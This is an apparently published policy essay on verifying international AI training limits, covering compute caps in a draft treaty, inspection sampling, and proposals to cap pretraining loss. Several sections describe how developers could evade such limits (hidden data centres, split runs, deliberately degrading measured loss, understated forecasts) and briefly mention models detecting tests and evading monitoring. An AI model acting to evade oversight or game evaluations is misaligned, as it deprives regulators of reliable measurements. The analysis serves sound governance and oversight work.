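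Iran accepted the new rule in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007, it wrote to the IAEA to say it was going back to the old one. The IAEA did not accept this because, according to its *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), a state cannot change such an arrangement without the agency's agreement.

In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow near the city of Qom. Inspectors found the plant at an advanced stage of construction, with space for about 3,000 centrifuges but no centrifuges or nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) records Iran's statement that construction began in the second half of 2007 and that the plant would start operating in 2011. If nuclear material had arrived on the first day of 2011, the old rule would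 have required a report by early July 2010. Iran's report was therefore more than nine months early under the old rule, but about two years late under the new one.

The date of the decision was also in dispute. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the new rule. Iran said the site became a nuclear project only after the letter of March 2007, when it considered itself free of that rule. It also said the site was one of several built as refuges in case of military attack, which may explain the earlier construction. The IAEA could not settle the matter from satellite images, so it asked for the original design documents and access to the people in charge.

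The penalty for being late was also unclear. Six months before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's legal adviser had considered Iran's refusal to report other facilities under the new rule. The adviser concluded that the refusal was inconsistent with Iran's detailed arrangements with the agency, but difficult to call a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. That agreement requires only that information be provided "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the agency had for many years accepted the 180-day rule as meeting this standard. The drafters had moved the reporting deadline earlier in a subsidiary document but left the main obligation vague.

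Later decisions clarified the duty, but Iran still did not comply. In 2010, the Security Council decided that Iran must apply the new rule, according to the United Nations (2011). The agency's governing board was still calling on Iran to do so in 2024 (IAEA 2024). On 12 June 2025, Iran notified the agency of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the agency canceled its planned visit. More than eight months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

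An earlier trigger therefore gives an authority more time only if outsiders can tell when the triggering event happened. A decision is easy to backdate or postpone on paper. For AI, the decision to train a model would be just as hard to date, but the construction of a large data center would be easier to see.

### A ban at 10^24 operations

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives a full treaty text with commentary. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day. Scher and colleagues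 say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Any state or company could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24, it would need approval before starting. Above 10^24, a tenth of the EU's notification threshold, training would be illegal. The example run, at 8×10^24 FLOP, would be eight times the limit. It would pass 10^22 in about 42 minutes and 10^24 on the third day.

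A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training. Scher and colleagues included it because between 50 and 100 existing models had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by mid-2025. Many of these are public and a treaty can't recall them, but it can stop people from improving them substantially. The limit would also apply to new models, because the text defines post-training as any run that follows a model's pretraining. This matters because developers now get so much ability from reinforcement learning.

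Before a run in the middle band, the state must give the technical body all the training code, an estimate of the total FLOP, and access to all the training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the data center and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behavior. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, which the developer reports as it makes them.

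This is a much fuller declaration than the EU's estimate to two significant figures. It would also give inspectors from a rival power access to a company's most valuable secrets. They would not be allowed to take data or storage devices away, but they could remember what they read. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks and consider it worth taking.

They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. They chose to limit FLOP instead because operations are fairly easy to define and count. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for a numerical cap, but their own cap allows no tolerance above it. Instead, they leave a margin by setting the cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP and would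 have been illegal under their cap.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same compute limits and much of the same wording, but differs mainly in who decides. It accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
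| Who approves a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors, in writing; either can refuse | A new international agency; 30 days of silence counts as approval |
| Techniques allowed in such a run | Only those on an approved list | No list |
| Who learns about it | The technical body, the United States and China | The agency, which tells others only if it finds a violation |
| Who can change the compute limits for good | The United States and China, by consensus | A council of 15 states, by majority if it cannot agree within 24 hours |
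| Who can order an inspection of a suspected site | The United States and China, by consensus | The same council, by majority |

The 30-day rule in the book's draft gives developers some certainty, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. Only states that have joined the treaty can appeal excessive delays. The MIRI agreement has no deadline, so an inspector could block a competitor's run by not signing off on it.

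### Checking chip use against the declaration

A declared plan is of little use unless somebody can check what the chips are doing. Both drafts would require owners to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility under constant monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose this size because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore do a small run unobserved, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

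The operator of a declared facility tells the inspectors which workloads its chips are running. The inspectors compare this account with readings of power, heat and network traffic, and can rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. If these methods don't give them enough assurance, the chips must stay switched off.

In effect, the inspectors are balancing an account. Over 30 days, the cluster in the example run delivers about 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that the operator declares that all of it went to answering users' questions with an old model, when in fact some of it went to training a new one. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 10% of the total, and one of 10^22 only about 0.1%. If the inspectors rerun n randomly chosen pieces of declared work, and a share f of these pieces are false, the chance of finding at least one is

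P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the inspectors reran 50 pieces, they would have a better than 99% chance of catching the larger run but only about a 5% chance of catching the smaller one. To catch the smaller one with 95% probability, they would need to rerun about 3,000. This assumes that the pieces are of equal size, that the operator cannot guess which ones the inspectors will choose, and that a rerun always exposes a false piece. The method looks well suited to enforcing the ban but much less suited to enforcing the lower limit, at least in big data centers.

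Physical restrictions could help. With 2025 algorithms, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could require slow cables in facilities that only serve users. Reinforcement learning makes this less reliable because it uses much of its compute to generate attempts at tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

The test-ban experience also suggests agreeing on the instruments before a dispute arises. In 1988, each superpower let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions, and both gained confidence in the method. Leading AI countries could similarly calibrate their power and network readings on a few training runs whose token counts both sides know.

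### Changing the limits

Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body can change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the agreement from pressure to weaken it, but it would also keep limits in place after they have become too high. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the example run with about 9×10^23 FLOP, just below the ban. If the technical body responded by lowering the limit to 10^23, either government could restore the old limit a month later by withholding its consent. The majority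 vote in the book's draft avoids this, but it is hard to imagine either power agreeing to let other states outvote it.

The technical body would get its evidence from tests of models trained in the middle band. If these models became more capable for the same compute, it would know that the limits were too high. This is a sensible use of capability tests because the results, though too late to decide whether a particular run may start, arrive in time to adjust the limit for later runs.

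### Why the drafts also restrict research

Lowering the limits would not be enough if methods kept improving. As the required compute fell, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start. Both drafts therefore restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

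The MIRI agreement covers research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or greatly reduce the compute needed. But researchers often don't know whether an idea will do this until they try it. The agreement rejects capability as a test for training runs because nobody can predict it, yet it uses a very similar test for research. The book's draft has a broader rule that covers any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of leading models. Researchers could apply that rule more easily because it would cover nearly all work on training methods, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

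Two other provisions make the research rule easier to follow. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP can simply check before starting whether a technique is on the list of approved techniques. There is also a secure channel for reporting "inadvertent discoveries", which gives someone who stumbles on a forbidden improvement a lawful way to disclose it. This resembles the test ban's allowance for unintended breaches, although a discovery can spread in a way that an explosion can't.

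Enforcement would depend largely on keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and monitor where they work. They concede that a few researchers working on an unconventional approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

The agreement also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. Models have since become much better at research. If models can find better training methods themselves, monitoring a few thousand people will miss part of the work, and inspectors will have to look at what the models are asked to do. Scher and colleagues expected such monitoring to become harder the longer governments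 waited.

### Where the comparison with nuclear tests fails

The designers of a nuclear device fix its yield, within some error, when they build it, and the explosion is too fast for anyone to stop at 150 kilotons. A training run lasts for days or weeks, and its developer can count the operations as they happen. If the developer of the example run checked the count every hour, it could stop within 1.4×10^22 FLOP of any limit, which is 1.4% of 10^24. A compute cap therefore hardly needs an allowance for accidents, since almost any large overshoot would result from carelessness or intent.

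A model's capability is much more like a nuclear test's yield, since it becomes known only from the result. But an allowance for slight breaches would be more dangerous for AI. A 160-kiloton test uses up the device and leaves the state with some data, whereas a model that turns out to be slightly too capable still exists afterwards and can be copied, run or stolen.

A kiloton also stays the same from year to year, so the test-ban negotiators could set their limit once. But as methods improve, a given number of operations produces a more capable model. An AI treaty therefore needs somebody with the power to lower its limit, which is why the voting rules matter so much.

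A compute cap needs little tolerance, but the MIRI agreement would be safer with some. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. It also permits states to respond to such attempts with sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. A company that went 1% over the limit by miscounting would formally fall under the same presumption as a secret government project. The agreement has a procedure for clarifying ambiguous cases within days, and no state would bomb a data center over so small an error. Still, an explicit margin of perhaps 2%, with a duty to stop and report, would barely reduce safety and would remove a pretext for attack.

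### Getting round the limits

Hidden sites are the most serious threat to any of these rules, as Fordow showed. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures for chip speed, 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and 100 chips in about four months, so a state could break the ban at a site its rivals might never notice.

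They propose combining sales records, tracking of new chips from the factory onwards, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice. The records are probably the best tool for chips made after the agreement begins, because so few companies make chips, but they are weaker for chips already bought and resold. The inspections are flawed because the United States or China could veto any inspection on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence about the other, much as the Americans once had to judge Soviet nuclear tests from a distance.

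Developers could also stay just below the limits. A single run of 9.9×10^23 FLOP is not much of a problem if the cap is as conservative as intended. A series of runs on the same model is more worrying, because neither draft has a clear rule for adding them up. A hundred rounds of post-training at 9×10^21 FLOP each would need no approval, yet together they would come to nine times the post-training limit. The agreement restricts research into methods designed to evade its thresholds, which might cover this. It would be simpler to count all training on a model together, as the EU does, or to copy the test ban's rule for grouped explosions. The agreement could also include a version of the test ban's right to measure a few of the largest tests below the threshold. If inspectors could examine some of each country's biggest undeclared runs every year, developers would gain less by staying at 9.9×10^21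 FLOP.

Late changes of plan need stricter treatment for AI than for chemicals. Five days' notice is reasonable for a factory that wants to make another batch, but in five days the cluster in the example run could perform 1.7×10^24 FLOP, well over the ban's limit. The test ban's 180-day delay would prevent this, but leaving that cluster idle for 180 days would cost about $86 million. It would be enough to make the developer stop at its declared figure, as any permit should, until inspectors have reviewed the new plan. The pre-approved changes in the MIRI agreement would let developers make minor changes without this delay. Developers would need that often, given that the K2 team went back to earlier checkpoints 40 times. A developer might ask for so many "small" changes that the original plan meant little, but inspectors could refuse to pre-approve anything that raises the total compute or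 adds a stage of training.

Finally, a developer or state could deliberately use up an allowance meant for accidents. The 1974 understanding provided only for consultation, so a state that planned its tests close to the 150-kiloton limit could have exceeded it once or twice every year and called the breaches accidental. Yields were too uncertain for anyone to prove otherwise. An AI treaty could discourage this by deducting several times any overshoot from the developer's limit for its next run, without anyone having to prove intent.

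## Forecasting loss so that it can be declared

The designers of a nuclear device could estimate its yield before the test, and the 1990 protocol gave the other side rights that depended on the estimate. AI developers can make a similar estimate of loss. They train much smaller models first, work out how loss falls as models and data grow, and use that to forecast the full run's final loss. If the forecast were accurate enough, a rule could apply to it, and loss would become an ex ante test.

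Drafters have a good reason to want this, because a compute threshold misses models that have become strong through better methods. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is below the California and New York thresholds. Loss falls when training methods improve as well as when compute grows, so a limit on loss would catch some of the progress that a compute threshold misses.

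### The scaling law

The usual forecast uses a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in a paper best known for a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

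Researchers estimate the five constants from experiments because theory does not supply them. They train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss, and use software to find the constants that best fit the results. The DeepMind team did this with more than 400 models and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To forecast a larger run, a developer puts its planned N and D into the formula.

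For the example run, with 200 billion parameters and 6.7 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.058 + 0.105, or about 1.854. If the developer trained the same model up to 10^25 FLOP, the loss would be about 1.847. A quarter more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.35%.

Suppose a rule requires notice of any run that will take the loss below 1.847. The developer can be sure a run is exempt only if the forecast loss, minus the agreed error, is still above that limit. The table shows which runs of this model would be in doubt.

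| Forecast error | Runs that could end on either side of the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 8.5×10^24 to 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
| 0.5% | 7.3×10^24 to 1.4×10^25 FLOP |
| 1% | 5.4×10^24 to 2.1×10^25 FLOP |

If the loss forecast could be off by half a percent, the developer of the example run could not tell whether it had to give notice. The range of doubt would be about as wide as the one the EU's 30% tolerance creates for compute, because E, which no amount of compute can reduce, makes up 91% of the predicted loss. A forecast of loss therefore has to be much more precise than an estimate of compute to be as useful.

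### How good the forecasts have been

The 2022 constants do not meet this standard. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, reconstructed much of DeepMind's data from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again. Their constants give the example run a loss of about 1.916, 3.4% higher than the original constants give. The difference is about ten times the effect on loss of using a quarter more compute, although both teams used data from the same experiments.

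OpenAI did better with GPT-4 in 2023. It trained smaller models with the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve to their losses on some of its own code. GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the curve. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders could not check the forecast. Its newly published losses don't help either, because they are each model's results rather than the company's forecasts.

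A developer today could not reuse another company's constants and would have to fit them again for its own text and methods. For example, OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o3 have losses of about 0.90 on code, far below the formula's supposed minimum of 1.69. This does not refute the formula, because code is more predictable than ordinary web text and the unit may differ too.

Better data change the constants as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. A forecast based on last year's data would therefore tend to predict too high a loss.

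### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

Loss became an active policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In the accompanying essay, Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space, so prediction and compression are equivalent. In Pachocki's view, most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that pretraining creates. If so, progress in compression would be the main source of surprising new abilities, and loss would be a natural way to track that progress.

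The essay's forecast is about levels of loss, not particular runs. In the passage that Davidmanheim reproduces, Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking model behavior to work less well at that level, and models to detect more often that they are being tested.

Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The passage gives no figure for the first limit, and OpenAI staff immediately said they were not making a specific proposal.

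Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The reply calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks of using it as a limit, summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the figure by altering their training setup or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

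Kaplan's more basic point, as Faisal reports it, is that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A low forecast loss is therefore good evidence that a model will be strong, but a model with a high forecast loss may be strong too. For instance, a cap set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. This is a serious flaw in a cap meant to be sufficient by itself. It matters less for a duty to notify, which could apply to any run with a low forecast loss, while other tests could cover the rest.

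### A margin or a stopping rule

Developers must not cross Pachocki's limits, and this rule is harder to comply with than a duty to give notice. A developer could plan for a loss safely above the limit, or measure the loss during training and stop in time.

A safety margin can greatly reduce the compute a developer can plan to use. If the limit were 1.847, a developer with a forecast error of 0.5% could plan to use only about 7.3×10^24 FLOP on its 200-billion-parameter model, although the limit would on average allow 10^25. With an error of 1%, it could plan for only 5.4×10^24. Developers would have a strong reason to improve their forecasts, but also to understate how uncertain those forecasts were.

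Stopping a run when its measured loss reaches the limit is more precise than forecasting the loss. By the 2022 formula, the loss falls by only about 0.001 a day toward the end of the example run, so a developer that measured it daily would overshoot by less than 0.1%. The measurements need care because developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which can reduce the loss further. Stopping also gives an authority no advance warning, so it would make sense to use the forecast to decide who has to give notice and a stopping rule to enforce the limit. A wrong forecast would then lead to a late or unnecessary notice, but the developer could still keep within the limit.

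### When a company's past trend breaks

If an authority distrusted a developer's forecast and extended the company's past results instead, it could be badly wrong, as OpenAI's figures show. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

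If an authority had extended the old line in February, it would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November, whereas the new line gives a fall of almost 0.12. On a loss of around 0.9, the error is about 11%, more than 20 times the half percent that was already too much for the example run. The authority would also have overestimated how long it had to prepare. Loss would take nine years to fall from 0.90 to 0.70 at the old rate, but about 15 months at the new one. OpenAI's models would then pass through Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks.

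The cause of the break matters when designing a rule. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. On this account, a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, put two years of ordinary research into use at once, and larger runs followed. The post presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, OpenAI's researchers could probably have predicted the drop from their small trial runs, though nobody could have predicted it from the published losses of earlier models.

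OpenAI's chart shows loss by date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help outsiders tell whether OpenAI was just using more compute or using it more efficiently. A scaling-law forecast would handle the first case, since compute is one of its inputs, but would need new constants for the second.

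The break itself is also in some doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted using only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer produced fewer, longer tokens, loss per token would rise and hide some of the progress between the two models.

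Two indexes of model capabilities show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Their hypothesis appears in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

The developer's trial runs are therefore a much better basis for forecasts in notices than its history. An authority could still check forecasts against that history and ask for an explanation whenever one is far from the old trend. If the developer has changed its methods, the authority should also ask about forecasts that stay close to the trend.

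### Methods that pay off only at scale

Trial runs can mislead even an honest developer, because some methods help more as training gets larger. A developer that tests such a method only on small models may see no benefit.

In two hypothetical methods, the loss exceeds the minimum E by k × (C/10^20)^(−s), where C is compute. The old method has k = 0.60 and s = 0.12. The new method has k = 0.62 and s = 0.14, so its loss is slightly higher at C = 10^20 but falls faster as compute grows.

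| Training compute | Loss above the minimum, old method | Loss above the minimum, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 8×10^22 FLOP | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 8×10^24 FLOP | 0.155 | 0.128 |

A developer with only one trial at 10^20 FLOP would conclude that the new method was slightly worse. But at the size of the example run, the new method would lower the loss by 0.027, about four times as much as using 25% more compute would. A forecast that treated the two methods as roughly equal would therefore put the run on the wrong side of many possible limits.

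The developer could avoid most of this error by training models of several sizes. Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, the new method's disadvantage shrinks from 0.14 to 0.02, which suggests that it will be ahead with a little more compute. But the developer would still be extrapolating the trend to 80,000 times as much compute, which would magnify any small error in s. A trial with 1% of the planned compute would be a much safer basis for the forecast. For the example run, this would take all 10,000 chips less than six hours and cost about $110,000. An authority could reasonably require such a trial for any run near a limit.

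The same problem affects research on how quickly methods improve. Patel and Han's figures apply to runs of 10^19 FLOP, about 800,000 times smaller than the example run. If some newer training recipes help more at larger scales, Patel and Han's estimate for better models may be too low for the runs regulators care about.

### Comparing companies

A common limit requires a common measurement, which the companies don't have yet. Each measures loss on its own data with its own software, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two published curves, not their levels, as oaoage notes. If Anthropic's curve is below OpenAI's at some date, this does not show that Anthropic's model predicts text better.

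Tokenizers are the easiest part to fix. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 1,000-word passage, with a total loss of 2,080. One splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.6. The other splits it into 1,600, so its loss per token is 1.3. The second looks much better but is no better at predicting the passage. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or bytes instead gives the same result for both models. When Davidmanheim raised this objection, OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the tokenizer wasn't hard, which is true for models that predict text one token at a time.

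Changes in what a model learns to do are harder to correct for. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in words missing from the middle of a text. The usual loss might then be a poor measure of the model's strength, and it is not clear whether such a change would count as cheating.

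The companies would also need a shared reference text. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, think a third party could produce one fairly easily. The choice of text might matter less than one would expect, since Ivanov found much the same relation between loss and capability over time whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture. But Ivanov studied models with public parameters, whose developers, unlike developers facing a legal limit, had no reason to do badly on the test.

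The text should also be long. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.006, which is as large as the gap in loss between the example run and one of 10^25 FLOP. With 10 million tokens, the standard error is about 0.0006. Both standard errors would be somewhat higher in practice, because neighboring tokens are related. An authority can easily reduce this error by using a longer text, but it can't easily reduce the error in the forecast.

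Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows how low loss can go. This minimum is E in the scaling law. If E were 0.50 for OpenAI's code, a fall in loss from 0.72 to 0.70 would remove 9% of the remaining avoidable loss. If E were 0.65, the same fall would remove 29%. Equally spaced limits on loss could therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

### Gaming a declared loss

Developers normally want their models to predict text as well as possible, but a limit on loss would make them want a strong model that appears to predict badly.

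Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a developer training a model never to output the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to some of the reference text, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this immediately, but a subtler version could be enough. If a model gave a probability of one in a million to one token in every thousand, its average loss would rise by about 0.012. That is almost twice the gap in loss between the example run and one of 10^25 FLOP.

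Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any skill the developer has hidden. The further training is particularly useful because it doesn't require proof of intent. Auditors could also list the tokens with the highest loss, where crude suppression would show up. The worst case is training data that damage the measured loss in a way further training can't easily reverse.

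A developer could get a similar effect by changing the order of training. If the reference text were code, the developer could leave most code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage, after the official measurement. To prevent this, the rule would have to require measurement after all training on ordinary text, including midtraining. Keeping the reference text secret and drawing it from many subjects would also help, because a developer could not then do badly on it without weakening the whole model.

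In a discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but accepted that a developer could trivially sabotage its model's results on a known dataset. Both could be right. Without auditors, a declared loss deserves much less trust than a declared number of operations, which the authority can check against chip-hours and cloud bills.

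A developer can also game its forecast before training starts. Suppose the developer of the example run expects a loss of 1.854 but files a forecast of 1.860. The filed figure minus half a percent is still above the limit of 1.847, so the developer would have no duty to notify. Nobody could prove bad faith, because the change is smaller than the forecast's stated error. The developer could also avoid the duty by filing its true forecast and claiming an error of only 0.25%.

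An authority could require developers to file the results of their trial runs and the code they used to fit the curve, then repeat the calculation itself. It could also set each developer's permitted error based on the accuracy of its past forecasts, with a wide default for newcomers. If honest forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that five models in a row turn out better than forecast is about 3%. But OpenAI's 13 published models span about four years, so at that average pace it would take about 18 months to observe five. An authority could eventually catch a persistent cheat this way, but not a company that cheats once, on its most important run.

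Finally, a developer could file an honest forecast and then change its methods. It might forecast a loss of 1.854 with an old data mix, then switch to a better one on day five without using more compute than it declared. Such changes can be legitimate. But a new data mix can raise the training loss by itself, as it did for the K2 team, so the developer should report its loss on the fixed reference text.

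The authority could treat each forecast as valid only for the data, model design and training method in the filing. A substantial change would then require a new forecast, though not necessarily a new waiting period. This would add little work, because a developer is unlikely to risk a new data mix on an $11 million run without trying it on small models first. If a change counted as substantial only when it was expected to alter the loss by, say, 0.1% or more, developers would not have to report every small repair.

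### What a limit on loss leaves free

Even an accurate and honest forecast covers only pretraining, and a cap on loss would give companies a reason to put their effort elsewhere. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that they would train smaller base models and then do more post-training. Ivanov estimates that a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the results for public models apply to the leading companies. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably design even stronger models despite the cap.

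Companies could also keep improving their pretraining methods while they waited, as Lorica notes. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could get from 8×10^24 FLOP what had taken 2.4×10^25 a year earlier. If the companies then raised the limit, or one of them broke it, capabilities could jump. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods, and another developer could then use them.

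Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, even in a simple version that only forbids models with lower perplexity for a few months. They consider it worse than some alternatives but better than nothing, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Methods left unused during a cap would make it harmful overall only if the later burst of progress outweighed the time gained. They expect auditors to notice the worst attempts to game the standard, after which the companies could amend it. They would much prefer a version that also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

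Their argument is stronger for a voluntary standard than for a statute. Companies that want a limit to work can fix its definition within weeks, whereas a legislature may take years, and a company facing a fine will look for gaps in the meantime. A statute could still require companies to include forecasts of loss in a notice, where an error does less harm, and the notices would provide a record of how accurate the forecasts are.

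Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. The first two measures require a finished model, so a developer could declare only forecasts of them before training.

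## Forecasting capability, and duties based on what was foreseeable

A loss forecast gives an authority an estimate of how well a model will predict text. Lawmakers usually care about more specific abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a pathogen. To forecast those abilities before training, a developer has to estimate loss from planned compute, and then task performance from that loss. It also has to allow for post-training, tools and prompts that it may not have designed yet.

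A small forecasting error can become a large one when a developer uses predicted loss to forecast task performance. Suppose an intrusion requires 50 correct actions in a row, and the developer expects its model to get each one right 98% of the time. The model would then complete 0.98^50, or about 36%, of its attempts. If the true rate per action were 97%, it would complete 22%, and at 99% it would complete 61%. Even a forecast for single actions that is accurate to within one percentage point is therefore a poor guide to performance on the whole task. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which reduces this effect.

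### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan published capability scores as well as losses in December 2026, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology press article, lists many of them. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that Epoch AI describes on its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

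| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

As before, losses are comparable only within a company. The scores are not strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup but tested OpenAI's models as they are available to the public.

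Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. The frontier's average pace is 16.6 points a year, according to an Epoch AI figure that Ivanov cites, so the rise equals about 16 months of progress. A forecaster who drew a straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and read off the score for o3's loss would have predicted about 128, which is 21 points too low. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of that error.

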